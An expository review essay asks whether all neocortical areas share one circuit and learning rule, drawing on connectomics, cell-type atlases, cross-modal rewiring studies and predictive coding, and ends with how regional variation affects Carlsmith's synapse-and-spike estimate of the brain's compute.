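The least certain part of the canonical circuit is the connection from layer 6 back to layer 4. These connections are common in some species and areas and scarce in others, and in rodents they often appear weak. Corticothalamic (CT) cells receive little input from nearby cells, and in mouse V1 they mainly inhibit the other layers by exciting inhibitory cells.

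The 1989 model also treated all inhibitory cells as one population. Luhmann (2023), in *Dynamics of neocortical networks*, calls the model an important starting point but describes a far more complex inhibitory system, in which different cell types target the cell body, the dendrites, the start of the axon or other inhibitory cells. Some inhibitory connections weaken when cells fire repeatedly and others strengthen, so the balance between them shifts during a burst of activity.

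Researchers have applied the circuit beyond cat V1. Heinzle and colleagues used it in 2007 to model the primate frontal eye field, which helps direct gaze. *The contribution of transcranial magnetic stimulation in the functional evaluation of microcircuits*, a 2013 paper, describes how Di Lazzaro and colleagues used it to interpret signals that magnetic pulses evoke from human motor cortex. In both cases, the researchers assumed the wiring and then checked whether the model's output looked right. Since scrambled networks can perform nearly as well as cortical ones on simple tasks, a good fit is only weak evidence that the wiring is the same across areas.

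Beul and Hilgetag think the connections between layers are unlikely to be the same in every area, because the layers themselves vary so much. V1 is at one extreme of cortical organisation, and agranular areas, which lack a clear layer 4, are at the other. Beul and Hilgetag propose working out a separate circuit for agranular cortex.

### Areas as variations on a shared plan

Harris and Shepherd take a middle position, borrowing the idea of serial homology from anatomy. Hands and feet have similar bones and muscles in the same basic arrangement, but their different sizes and proportions suit hands to grasping and feet to walking. On this view, cortical areas share cell classes and rules of connection but differ in quantities such as the number of cells in each class, the strength of their synapses and how easily the cells fire.

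The largest reported differences between cortical areas and species are in layer 4. Spiny stellate cells, the star-shaped cells described in textbooks as typical of this layer, are present in V1 of cats and monkeys but not rodents, and are generally absent from the auditory cortex. In cats, layer 4 neurons become selective for orientation by combining thalamic inputs that respond to light with inputs that respond to dark. In tree shrews, those inputs go to separate sublayers, and neurons combine them only in layers 2 and 3. Anatomists traditionally described the motor cortex as having no layer 4, but the expression of layer 4 genes there suggests it has a rudimentary one.

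Development may explain why layer 4 varies most. Gradients of gene expression across the young cortex set up a common plan with regional adjustments, and axons from the thalamus then reshape layer 4, which receives them. Without thalamic activity, rodents' whisker barrels do not form, and some layer 4 cells never become spiny stellate cells.

Harris and Shepherd's most striking example is the effect of running on sensory cortex in mice. In both V1 and the auditory cortex, running activates inhibitory cells called Vip cells. These mainly inhibit other inhibitory cells, so activating them should release excitatory cells from inhibition. Responses to visual stimuli do increase in the upper layers of V1, but responses to sound decrease in the auditory cortex. The wiring diagrams of the two areas look identical, so Harris and Shepherd suggest that differences in the strengths of the connections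 reverse the result. If they are right, finding the same wiring in every area would be weak evidence that every area performs the same computation.

Outside layer 4, they found little evidence of major differences in local wiring between areas. How much this means depends on how thoroughly anyone had looked, and such differences are hard to detect. A cubic millimetre of rodent cortex contains about 10⁵ neurons and 10⁹ synapses. That many neurons could form 10¹⁰ connections, but more than half of the synapses may belong to axons from elsewhere, and a connected pair typically shares four or five. That leaves roughly 10⁸ connections, or about 1 per cent of the possible ones. Physiologists who test pairs of cells find rates above 10 to 20 per cent only for particular combinations. If the true rate were 10 per cent in one area and 15 per cent in another, they would need to test about 700 pairs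 in each area to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Most of the connections in Harris and Shepherd's diagram come from the whisker and motor areas of rodents, and they acknowledge that many remain untested elsewhere. Luhmann cites work showing that layer 4 differs between the visual and somatosensory cortex of adult mice, both well-studied areas, in its cell types and internal connections. *A Closer Look at Corticothalamic “Loops”*, a 2021 paper on the connections from cortex to thalamus, interprets similar facts more sceptically than Harris and Shepherd do. It describes a basic pattern of connections that is recognisable across the senses and across mammals, but says that the detailed circuitry and functionally important quantities vary by area and species.

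### What cell types reveal

Gene-expression surveys can test whether cortical areas contain the same types of cell. Researchers measure which genes are active in thousands of individual cells or nuclei, then group the cells into types by how similar their gene activity is. If two areas contain different types, the wiring between types cannot be identical in both.

Tasic and colleagues (2018), in *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, sorted about 24,000 cells from mouse V1 and a motor area near the front of the cortex into 133 types. Nearly all the inhibitory types occurred in both areas, but most of the excitatory types occurred in only one. The broad excitatory classes, including IT, PT and CT cells, were present in both, which fits the comparison of cortical areas with hands and feet. Because most of the fine excitatory types are not shared, the wiring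 among them cannot be literally the same in both areas. Excitatory cells make up about four-fifths of cortical neurons.

Hodge and colleagues (2019), in *Conserved cell types with divergent features in human versus mouse cortex*, did a similar survey of the human middle temporal gyrus and found 75 cell types. Most had a recognisable counterpart in mice, but the counterparts differed in proportion, position among the layers, shape and gene activity. Some of these differences could be due to cortical area instead of species, because the human tissue came from a temporal area and the mouse data from V1 and motor cortex.

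*Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (Jorstad et al., 2023), a later atlas, separates differences between areas from differences between species by comparing eight areas in humans alone. It found the same 24 broad subclasses of cell in every area, but the proportions of the excitatory subclasses varied considerably. V1 again stood out, with a higher ratio of excitatory to inhibitory cells, a larger population of layer 4 cells and some specialised inhibitory types.

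Cells of one type can also behave differently in different areas. In *Intrinsic neuronal diversity as a substrate for cortical area specialization*, Feyerabend, Pommer and colleagues (2026) compared neurons from V1 and the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in working memory. They recorded from brain slices from 51 marmosets, which are small monkeys, and kept 483 neurons, mostly from layers 1 to 3. A classifier trained on mouse neurons sorted the marmoset neurons into three broad types with about 89 per cent accuracy, using only their electrical properties, so the main types are similar in the two species.

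Cells of the same type differed a great deal between the two areas. Excitatory cells in the prefrontal cortex needed 3.4 times as much current to fire as those in V1 (85 picoamperes against 25), while fast-spiking inhibitory cells in the prefrontal cortex needed less than half as much as those in V1 (77.5 picoamperes against 175). The prefrontal excitatory cells also had longer dendrites, which explains much of their lower excitability. Feyerabend and colleagues did not measure connections, so their results are evidence about the quantities in Harris and Shepherd's scheme but not about its wiring rules.

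The rodent data may make areas look more alike than they are in primates. Feyerabend and colleagues cite earlier work in which pyramidal cells differed clearly in shape between V1 and the prefrontal cortex of macaques, but not between V1 and the frontal cortex of mice. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a 2024 review, puts more weight on similarities between species. Its main evidence is that mammals share neuron types and connection patterns, and that single excitatory synapses have similar effects in different species despite large differences in cell size. The two positions are compatible because the review compares species, while the marmoset study by Feyerabend and colleagues compares two areas of one brain.

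### What the wiring maps cover

A connectome is a map of the connections in a piece of tissue. To make one at the level of synapses, researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each cell through the images. The map contains every synapse in the volume, which removes the main weakness of testing pairs of cells.

*Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex* (Loomba et al., 2022) compared samples from mice, macaques and humans. The share of inhibitory cells was about 2.5 times as large in the human samples as in the mouse samples, but pyramidal cells received a roughly similar balance of inhibitory and excitatory synapses in both species. The additional inhibitory cells mostly connected to other inhibitory cells, forming a much larger network. So a count of inhibitory cells would be misleading about how much inhibition pyramidal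 cells receive, and the wiring between two broad cell classes can differ substantially between species that have both.

The largest map of mouse cortex is the MICrONS project's 2025 reconstruction of four neighbouring visual areas in one mouse. The team first recorded the responses of many of its neurons to videos in the living mouse. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding et al., 2025) matched these recordings to the map and found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect. This "like-to-like" rule held within layers, across layers and between visual areas, including in the connections that run back to V1 from later areas. This is some of the best evidence so far for a wiring rule shared between areas, but all four areas process vision, so it doesn't show whether the rule holds in the motor or prefrontal cortex.

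*Inhibitory specificity from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* (Schneider-Mizell et al., 2025) used the MICrONS data to map the inhibitory connections in a vertical sample of more than 1,300 neurons. Individual inhibitory cells chose their targets much more selectively than the 1989 model allowed, and many connected to particular combinations of the fine excitatory types that Tasic and colleagues found to differ between areas. A similar census outside the visual cortex would therefore have a different list of excitatory targets.

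The cubic millimetre of human cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues reconstructed comes from one area of one patient, so it can't show whether wiring differs between areas. Most other large, densely reconstructed volumes come from mice, and *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* noted in 2021 that volumes big enough to hold a complete microcircuit existed only for limited parts of the mouse brain.

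Javier DeFelipe thinks that a dense map of a small piece of one mouse cannot establish the general wiring plan of even a single area. In *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* (2016), he recommended looking for rules in sparser data from several animals and several areas. A property that recurs in motor, visual and frontal cortex would be a better candidate for a general rule than one measured precisely in a single place. Luhmann also points out that even the most detailed connectome contains no direct information about how synapses release and take up their transmitters, or how their receptors respond. So two areas could have matching connectomes and still differ in the ways that Feyerabend and colleagues found in marmosets.

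## Do all cortical areas compute or learn in the same way?

Two cortical areas whose wiring diagrams look identical can still respond in opposite ways, as the visual and auditory cortex do when mice run. Researchers have therefore looked for more direct evidence that cortical areas compute in the same way.

The claim covers both a shared operation and a shared learning rule. Areas with the same learning rule could still end up performing very different operations, because they would learn from different inputs. Most of the evidence for a common rule comes from animals and people whose cortex received unusual input or lost some of its usual input.

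### Visual input in the auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's laboratory ran the best-known experiments of this kind, on ferrets. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes surgery on ferrets one day after birth. The surgery cut off the normal sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus and removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eyes normally end. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the primary auditory cortex (A1). The surgery left the connections from thalamus to cortex intact, so any visual organisation that developed in A1 had to come from the signals it received.

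Sharma and colleagues showed the adult ferrets gratings (patterns of parallel bars) at several angles and mapped activity by measuring slight changes in the light reflected by the cortex. Rewired A1 had developed patches of cells that preferred the same angle, along with "pinwheels", where patches for different angles meet. The A1 of two normal ferrets did not respond to the gratings. Single cells in rewired A1 were as selective for angle as cells in V1, and cells in both areas fired about 14 spikes per second on average. The connections within the cortex had also changed. A tracer injected at one spot labelled about 4 patches of connected cells in normal A1 but about 12 in rewired A1, the same as in V1.

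The rewired map still differed from a normal one, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in V1. Stretching a V1 map to twice its length and width would produce the same drop, but the rewired map was also less regular, so enlargement doesn't explain all of the difference. These figures come from four rewired and three normal animals. The input may account for some of the difference, because most of the fibres reaching rewired A1 came from a different class of retinal cell than those supplying V1.

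Sur and other colleagues also tested whether ferrets could use the rewired cortex. They rewired one hemisphere, trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds, and then showed lights that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets responded as they did to other lights. After the researchers destroyed rewired A1, the animals mostly failed to detect these lights but still detected sounds. Ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to tell coarse gratings from fine ones, though with lower acuity than normal vision.

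Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but think people read too much into them. They would call an area reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation that it does not perform in a normal animal, and uses that computation to guide behaviour. The behavioural tests don't show that the ferrets used the new orientation map, because neither detecting a light nor the harder task of telling coarse gratings from fine ones requires such a map. Makin and Krakauer think that A1 and V1 already performed similar operations before the surgery, and Sur's group reached much the same conclusion.

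That is still a form of uniform computation, but it is limited to the primary sensory areas. In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) question whether neuroscientists should be looking for a single cortical circuit at all. In the accompanying FAQ, they point out that the rerouted fibres, as they grew, probably followed molecular cues that the visual and auditory pathways share, and that these cues might not work in a very different area such as the prefrontal cortex. They knew of no successful attempt to reroute vision to the prefrontal cortex, and nine years later Makin and Krakauer still considered it an open question.

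Mao and Pallas (2013), in *Cross-Modal Plasticity Results in Increased Inhibition in Primary Auditory Cortical Areas*, describe earlier experiments in which rerouting visual input to ferrets' auditory cortex also made it less precisely tuned to sound frequency and disrupted its map of frequencies. In their own experiments, blocking inhibition broadened the cells' tuning more in these ferrets than in normal ones, which suggests that the cortex partly compensates with stronger inhibition.

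### The visual cortex of blind people

In people blind from birth, the visual cortex develops without signals from the eyes. Brain scans show activity in V1 when blind people read Braille. Researchers tested whether this activity contributes to reading by using transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which briefly disrupts a patch of cortex with magnetic pulses. Blind readers made twice as many Braille errors when the pulses were aimed at the back of the head as when they were fired into the air.

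Makin and Krakauer doubt that this means V1 had taken over the sense of touch. Pulses over V1 impaired Braille reading more than pulses over the area that handles touch for the reading hand, even though that area ought to matter most. Stimulating V1 also impairs blind people's processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may not have been errors of touch. And the effects of repeated pulses spread, so the disruption may have come from outside V1.

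Some blind people perceive their surroundings by clicking with their mouths and listening to the echoes. In *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*, Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011) scanned two experts, one who went blind early in life and one who went blind later. In both, echoes activated the part of the brain that contains V1.

Norman and Thaler (2019), in *Retinotopic-like maps of spatial sound in primary 'visual' cortex*, then tested whether V1 maps where the echoes come from. They played echoes to five blind experts from eight directions, ranging from 40 degrees left to 40 degrees right. They compared the resulting V1 activity with an atlas that uses the folds of a person's cortex to predict which part of V1 would normally respond to each part of the visual field. In three of the five experts, the activity matched the atlas significantly better than it did in the controls.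 Among the experts, the match correlated with skill at locating echoes (r = 0.96), although with only five people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to almost 1.

V1 normally maps positions in space, and in these echolocators it did so using sound instead of light. This fits the task-specific account, in which each area handles a particular kind of information, such as location, shape or motion, whichever sense supplies it. Deaf cats show a similar pattern. When researchers cooled an area that hearing cats use to locate sounds, deaf cats became worse at locating things by sight, while hearing cats' vision was unaffected. Cooling A1 had no effect on the deaf cats' vision.

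Some of these inputs may exist in everyone. Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024) taught echolocation to 12 blind and 14 sighted adults in *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*. After ten weeks, V1 responded more strongly to echoes in the two groups taken together. Ten weeks is probably too short for adults to grow new long-range connections, so the training more likely strengthened existing ones.

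The best evidence that cortex can take on an entirely different function comes from research on language and mathematics. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which the visual cortex of people blind from birth responds more strongly to sentences with more complex grammar, and its response to mathematical problems varies with their difficulty. People with stronger responses also do better on grammar tasks. Some neuroscientists conclude that the cortex is "pluripotent" at birth, meaning that any area could take on a wide range of functions. If so, people who lose their sight as adults should show weaker effects, and for language and mathematics they do.

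Makin and Krakauer reply that these complex tasks have too many confounds to show that V1 performs a new computation. Xiao and colleagues agree that nobody has conclusively demonstrated one, but they don't think that strengthening existing inputs can explain responses that depend on grammar or difficulty. Whether an area can perform a new computation may depend on the function. *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters*, a 2026 study, found that people blind from birth identify Braille letters with parietal and lateral occipital areas instead of the visual area that sighted readers use for written words. This result is hard to explain if every area keeps its usual task.

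Even so, the visual cortex keeps much of its normal organisation without sight. Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which the connections between V1 and neighbouring areas followed the usual map of the visual field, even in people born without eyes. Makin and Krakauer describe children who had dense cataracts removed, some as late as age 12, and could perceive some things immediately afterwards. They also saw the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. Some light may have reached their eyes before surgery, but if other functions had fully taken over their visual cortex, they should have recovered much more slowly.

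### Children with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, an operation called hemispherectomy. One man who lost his left hemisphere at age five later graduated from college and held a steady job. Since the left hemisphere is dominant for language in most people, his case suggests that the right hemisphere can also learn to handle language.

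Larger groups of patients also show some recovery, though it is often incomplete. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis*, a 2026 review of a disease that often leads to this operation, describes six patients who all recovered a verbal IQ above 70. Researchers counted that as normal, but 70 is two standard deviations below the average of 100. In another series of 44 patients, 64 per cent had stable cognitive function after surgery, meaning it was no worse than before the operation, when their brains were already diseased. *Rasmussen Encephalitis*, a 2024 review, reports that the right hemisphere can take over language after left hemispherectomy, but that patients usually still have significant deficits.

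Makin and Krakauer argue that the recovery is possible because the right hemisphere already processes language in most people, though less strongly than the left. Children with damage to the right hemisphere around birth also have language problems. In one person born without a left temporal lobe, language activated the same right-hemisphere areas as in people with intact brains. So these cases mainly show that an area can take over from the matching area in the other hemisphere, which has similar connections and probably similar cell types.

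Movement recovers less well. *Motor Recovery After a Hemispherectomy* reports on 115 children, the largest group studied, followed for an average of six years. Weakness on one side of the body was unchanged after surgery in 54 per cent, worse in 36 per cent and better in 10 per cent, although 83 per cent could walk on their own. The remaining cortex may still be able to learn to control the weak side but have too few fibres reaching the muscles there.

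Evidence from vision is mixed. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* examined people who had cortex used for visual recognition removed in childhood. They were worse than other people at recognising faces and objects, but not words.

### Normalisation and predictive coding

Neuroscientists have proposed several operations that every area might perform. Two of the best known are divisive normalisation and predictive coding.

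In divisive normalisation, a cell's response is its own input divided by the combined input of a pool of cells. The usual formula is

R_i = D_i^n / (σ^n + Σ_j D_j^n),

where D_i is the input to cell i, the sum covers every cell in the pool (including cell i), σ is a constant that sets the sensitivity, and n is often about 2. To see what this does, take n = 1 and σ = 10. A cell with an input of 10, in a pool whose inputs add up to 40, has a response of 10/50, or 0.20. If every input doubles, the response becomes 20/90, or 0.22. The response mostly reflects how a cell's input compares with the rest of the pool, so the same cells can work in dim and bright light.

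Carandini and Heeger called normalisation a canonical neural computation in 2012, because it describes responses in so many areas and species. But researchers have also found it in the retina and in the smell system of fruit flies, neither of which contains cortex. Finding it in every cortical area is therefore weak evidence that the areas share a circuit. Marcus and colleagues list several mechanisms that could produce it, including a balance of background excitation and inhibition. Normalisation also doesn't determine which features cells respond to or how they learn them, so two areas could normalise their inputs and have little else in common.

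Predictive coding is a more ambitious proposal because it includes a learning rule. Each area maintains a guess about what is causing its input and sends a prediction to the area below. The lower area subtracts the prediction from its own activity and passes only the error back up. If x is the activity in the lower area, r is the higher area's guess and W is the strength of the connections that carry the prediction, the error is

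e = x − W × r.

The higher area quickly adjusts r to reduce the error. The connections learn more slowly, each changing in proportion to the error at one end times the activity at the other. If the prediction is 8 and the activity is 10, the error is 2, and the active connections strengthen slightly so the next prediction is closer.

Bastos and colleagues (2012) mapped this scheme onto the canonical microcircuit, with pyramidal cells in the upper layers sending errors forward to later areas and pyramidal cells in the deep layers sending predictions back. They linked the errors to fast rhythms in the brain's electrical activity and the predictions to slower ones. In the 2024 work on a "ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif", fast rhythms were strongest in the upper layers and slower ones in the deep layers in all 14 areas of macaque cortex recorded. This fits part of their proposal, but the location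 of a rhythm doesn't show what the cells are computing.

Tests of error signals have given conflicting results. In 2012, Keller and colleagues had mice run through a virtual corridor that moved in step with them, then briefly froze the picture. Some cells in V1 responded strongly to the freeze, as expected if they signal a mismatch between what the mouse predicts it will see and what it sees. Other experiments surprise the animal with rare images, but these are harder to interpret because cells respond less to repeated stimuli, so a rare image may evoke a stronger response only because it has been repeated less.

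Westerberg, Bastos and colleagues (2024) separated the two explanations. They repeatedly showed mice and monkeys sequences of the same image ending in a different one, so that the animals would come to expect the change. Occasionally the last image repeated the one before it, which was unexpected but not a new image. Cells in early visual areas responded to the expected change but mostly not to the unexpected repeat, which produced responses mainly in later areas. If error signals of this kind occur only in some areas, the circuit that Bastos and colleagues proposed in 2012 is not universal, although the mouse experiments suggest that V1 may still signal errors about the animal's own movement.

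### Ten computations or one algorithm

Marcus and colleagues think the cortex is more like a microprocessor with a set of basic instructions. They give a preliminary list of ten kinds of computation and suggest that different areas specialise in different ones. Their evidence includes the finding that pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines as those in primary visual areas. They also note that most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken when a cell fires repeatedly, but some in the frontal cortex strengthen, which might help an area hold information after the stimulus has gone.

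Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, replied to the list point by point in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020). He thinks the whole cortex runs one algorithm, which builds small predictive models of the world, combines them into larger ones, and keeps those that best fit the evidence and lead to reward.

| Computation | Where Marcus and colleagues place it | Byrnes's reply |
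|---|---|---|
| Fast classification of what is perceived | Visual system | Every area does this |
| Recognising patterns in space and time | Sensory areas | The same inference also uses other senses and general knowledge |
| Efficient coding of inputs | Sensory and other systems | Every forward connection in the cortex needs it |
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex | Active models fade gradually |
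| Decision making | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia | The basal ganglia favour activity that predicts reward |
| Routing of information | Many areas | Part of the common algorithm |
| Gain control (normalisation) | Many areas | Part of the common algorithm |
| Putting events in sequence | Language, motor and prefrontal areas | Every area can learn sequences |
| Representing and transforming variables | Motor and higher areas | Every area spreads information across many cells |
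| Variable binding | Prefrontal and other higher areas | Small models combine into larger ones |

The basal ganglia are structures beneath the cortex that help select actions. Variable binding means attaching a particular value to a general role, such as making "dog" the subject of a sentence. Byrnes gives the example of "You jump", in which a model of "you" predicts a noun, a model of "jump" predicts a verb, and a larger model joins the two.

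Marcus and colleagues place routing and gain control in many cortical areas, so the disagreement is mostly about the other eight computations. Byrnes's replies vary in quality. He admits that he hadn't looked into working memory, and his account of decision making relies on structures outside the cortex. He later added a warning that he wrote the post early in his study of neuroscience and that it has "a number of mistakes and confusions". His list shows how one algorithm might cover all ten computations, but he didn't build a system that performs them.

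Byrnes allows that areas can differ in their settings, such as the density of a cell type, and that genes can specify a rough plan of which areas connect to which. He expects that if motor nerves came out of the visual cortex, it could learn to control movement, but less well than the motor cortex does. Most of the differences that Marcus and colleagues list could be settings. The main dispute is over how much of the brain's ability comes from the settings and the innate plan. Byrnes thinks the plan contributes little, but he isn't sure whether it involves tens of connections among a few regions or millions among thousands.

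The ten computations are also compatible with a common learning rule, because a single rule could produce working memory in one area and edge detection in another, just as one training method produces AI systems with very different skills. So Marcus and colleagues' list is evidence against a single operation across the cortex, but much weaker evidence against a single way of learning.

### The argument from deep learning

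In 2014, Marcus and colleagues also argued from the state of AI, writing that deep learning worked for recognising speech and images but had made little progress in reasoning or understanding language. That argument no longer works, because neural networks trained with the same general method now write fluent prose and prove difficult theorems.

Some people reverse the argument. They reason that if one method can learn to recognise images, produce speech and play Go, then intuition in such different domains doesn't need separate mechanisms, and a general algorithm becomes a simpler explanation for the cortex's flexibility.

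Probability theory shows how far this argument can go. Let G be the claim that the cortex uses one general learning algorithm, and let X be the claim that such an algorithm exists. G can only be true if X is true, so someone who learns that X is true should update to

P(G given X) = P(G) / P(X).

Someone who gave G a 30 per cent chance and X a 50 per cent chance should raise G to 60 per cent on learning that X is true. Someone who gave G the same chance but was already 90 per cent sure of X should raise it only to 33 per cent. The argument is therefore strong only for people who doubted that a general algorithm was possible. Once deep learning has established X, further successes can't raise the probability of G in this way.

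Deep learning resembles the cortex only loosely, which weakens it as evidence. The usual training method, backpropagation, sends error signals backwards through exactly the same connection strengths that carried the signals forwards, and neuroscientists know of no way for real synapses to do this. AI systems also often combine general learning with other components, such as search. AlphaGo Zero's neural network was rated 3,055 when it chose Go moves without looking ahead, and 5,185 when it also searched through possible future moves.

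Learning algorithms trained on natural images, sounds or touch often come to detect the same features as cells in the corresponding primary sensory areas. But several different algorithms produce these features, so the match isn't enough to identify which one the cortex uses, and it isn't evidence about areas beyond the primary sensory ones.

### How to tell one learning rule from many

Rerouting visual input to the prefrontal or motor cortex of a newborn animal would be the most informative version of the ferret experiment. If orientation maps appeared there, a common learning rule would become much more likely. Their absence would be harder to interpret, because the fibres might not have connected properly. Researchers would need to check that visual signals reached the area and made its cells fire before drawing conclusions from it.

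Physiologists could also measure learning directly by making pairs of connected cells fire at controlled times, recording how much the synapse strengthens or weakens, and repeating this for the same cell types in several areas. If the areas share one learning rule with different settings, the same equation should fit all of them with different constants. If synapses in one area changed only when a reward followed and those in another changed regardless, a single rule would need an extra variable to cover both.

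A learning rule with enough adjustable settings can fit almost anything, so a fair test would fix the settings in advance. For example, researchers could use data from several areas to work out how the settings depend on the mix of cell types, then predict how synapses learn in an area they hadn't used to build the model. If the prediction failed and each new area needed its own correction, the areas would in practice follow different rules.

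In blind people, the pluripotent account predicts that V1 activity during speech distinguishes sentences in the same way as activity in the usual language areas, and that disrupting V1 alone impairs grammar. The task-specific account predicts that V1's responses to speech reflect something it also processes in sighted people, such as timing or location. Comparing blind and sighted people on the same sentences would help separate the two accounts if researchers could rule out effects of attention and difficulty.

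## Does a count of synapses and spikes need a uniform cortex?

The mechanistic method assigns an amount of compute to each spike that arrives at a synapse. It uses totals and averages for the whole brain, so its estimate could be right even if the cortex is very uneven. Unevenness is a problem when researchers take an average from a few unusual places, or when a small group of cells accounts for most of the compute.

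### How the estimate works

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, divides the brain's work into signals that pass through synapses, firing decisions (whether a neuron fires, given its inputs), learning, and other kinds of signalling. For the synapses, the calculation is

F = N × r × c,

where N is the number of synapses, r is the average number of spikes each one receives per second, and c is the number of FLOPs needed per spike. He puts N at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, r at 0.1 to 1, and c at 1 to 100. The three low values give 10¹³ FLOP/s and the three high values give 10¹⁷. Taking the middle of each range, counted in orders of magnitude, gives 10¹⁵, which is also his best guess.

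The low value of c comes from the simplest description of a synapse, in which a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by some amount. A computer can represent that with one addition. The high value covers Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOPs for the way a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith rounded this up to 100 to leave room for complications he might have missed, and he says that his limits are not principled.

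There are 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron every millisecond, while a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives. These two differences roughly cancel, so Carlsmith again gets 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for firing decisions.

For learning, Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse. The simplest rules, which change a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent roughly doubles the compute needed to run a network. A model by Benna and Fusi that gives each synapse several variables changing at different speeds might multiply the compute by 2 to 30. Different cortical areas could therefore use different rules among these without pushing the total above 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second, so the dispute over a common learning rule hardly affects the estimate.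 Some machine learning methods would exceed this limit, because their compute per step grows much faster than the network does, but Carlsmith found nobody who thought the brain used them.

He judges that other signalling adds little, because most of it is slower, less precisely targeted or less common than ordinary spikes. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so even if imitating one took as much compute as imitating a neuron, they would at most double the total.

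### Whole-brain counts and local samples

The number of neurons is the most reliable input. The total of about 86 billion, which Carlsmith rounds to 100 billion, comes from counting cells in dissolved tissue, so it doesn't depend on one part of the brain resembling another.

Synapses are harder to count because they begin to decay soon after death and are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them. Researchers have therefore counted them in small blocks of tissue and extrapolated. Carlsmith's total corresponds to an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron.

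The riskiest extrapolation is from the cortex to the cerebellum, whose 69 billion neurons are mostly granule cells with few synapses each. Applying the temporal cortex's figure of roughly 8,000 synapses per neuron to the whole brain gives 7 × 10¹⁴ synapses, about five times the 1.3 × 10¹⁴ from applying it only to the cortex. That gap is larger than most reported differences between cortical areas in the number of neurons per square millimetre of surface.

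Firing rates also come from samples. Recordings in living animals usually show average rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. On one estimate, more than 90 per cent of neurons in cat V1 are "silent", meaning they fire so seldom that recordings miss them. The problem is smaller for inhibitory neurons and the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, which are usually active.

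For this reason, Carlsmith gives most weight to an argument from energy. Lennie (2003) estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second from the energy a spike uses and the energy available to the cortex. With assumptions that all tended to understate the energy a spike uses, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The energy supply limits the total number of spikes wherever they occur, so this estimate depends much less on which site is recorded.

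A count of synapses and spikes doesn't show how the spikes are distributed among areas, and most of the estimates that Carlsmith reviews use a single average. Martins and colleagues (2012) instead treated different regions and types of neuron separately, and got 4.3 × 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second for the whole brain, about four times Carlsmith's upper limit of 10¹⁵. The division into regions may not explain the difference, because many earlier estimates also assumed higher firing rates than Carlsmith does.

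Firing rates may well differ between cortical areas, since Feyerabend and colleagues found that excitatory cells were harder to fire in marmoset prefrontal cortex than in V1. But they worked with brain slices, which have lost most of their normal input, and in a living animal prefrontal cells might receive more input than V1 cells.

Differences in firing rate bias the estimate only if they correlate with differences in the number of synapses. For example, half the cortex might have 1.5 times the average number of synapses and 1.5 times the average firing rate, while the other half has 0.5 times both averages. The true number of spikes through synapses would then be (1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 times the product of the two averages. If the busier half had fewer synapses instead, it would be 0.75 times the product. A threefold difference between the halves in both quantities therefore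 moves the true number only 25 per cent from the estimate.

### How much regional variation adds

To illustrate how regional variation affects the whole estimate, suppose that the logarithm of the brain's compute follows a bell curve, and that Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ covers two standard deviations either side of 10¹⁵. One standard deviation is then one order of magnitude. Carlsmith doesn't interpret his range this way, so the numbers only show how errors of different sizes combine.

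Now suppose that the sampled tissue could be unrepresentative by a factor of three in either direction, also at two standard deviations. Three is 0.48 orders of magnitude, so one standard deviation of this error is 0.24. Independent errors combine by adding their squares:

√(1² + 0.24²) = 1.03.

The total spread grows by about 3 per cent, from 4 orders of magnitude to 4.1. Even a tenfold sampling error would widen it by only 12 per cent.

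This result depends partly on the width of the original range. Carlsmith multiplied all the low values together and all the high values together, which exaggerates the range if the three inputs are independent. If each input's range instead covers two standard deviations either side of its midpoint, adding the variances gives a combined standard deviation of 0.61 orders of magnitude. The threefold sampling error increases that by 7 per cent, which is still small. Two-thirds of the original variance comes from the computation needed per spike, which counting cells cannot determine.

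A threefold error is also a high estimate. Neuron numbers differ about threefold between some areas of one human hemisphere, but an average over several areas should be closer to the true value than the most extreme area is. Synapses seem to be spread more evenly than neurons, and Carlsmith's tenfold range for the number of synapses probably includes some of this error already.

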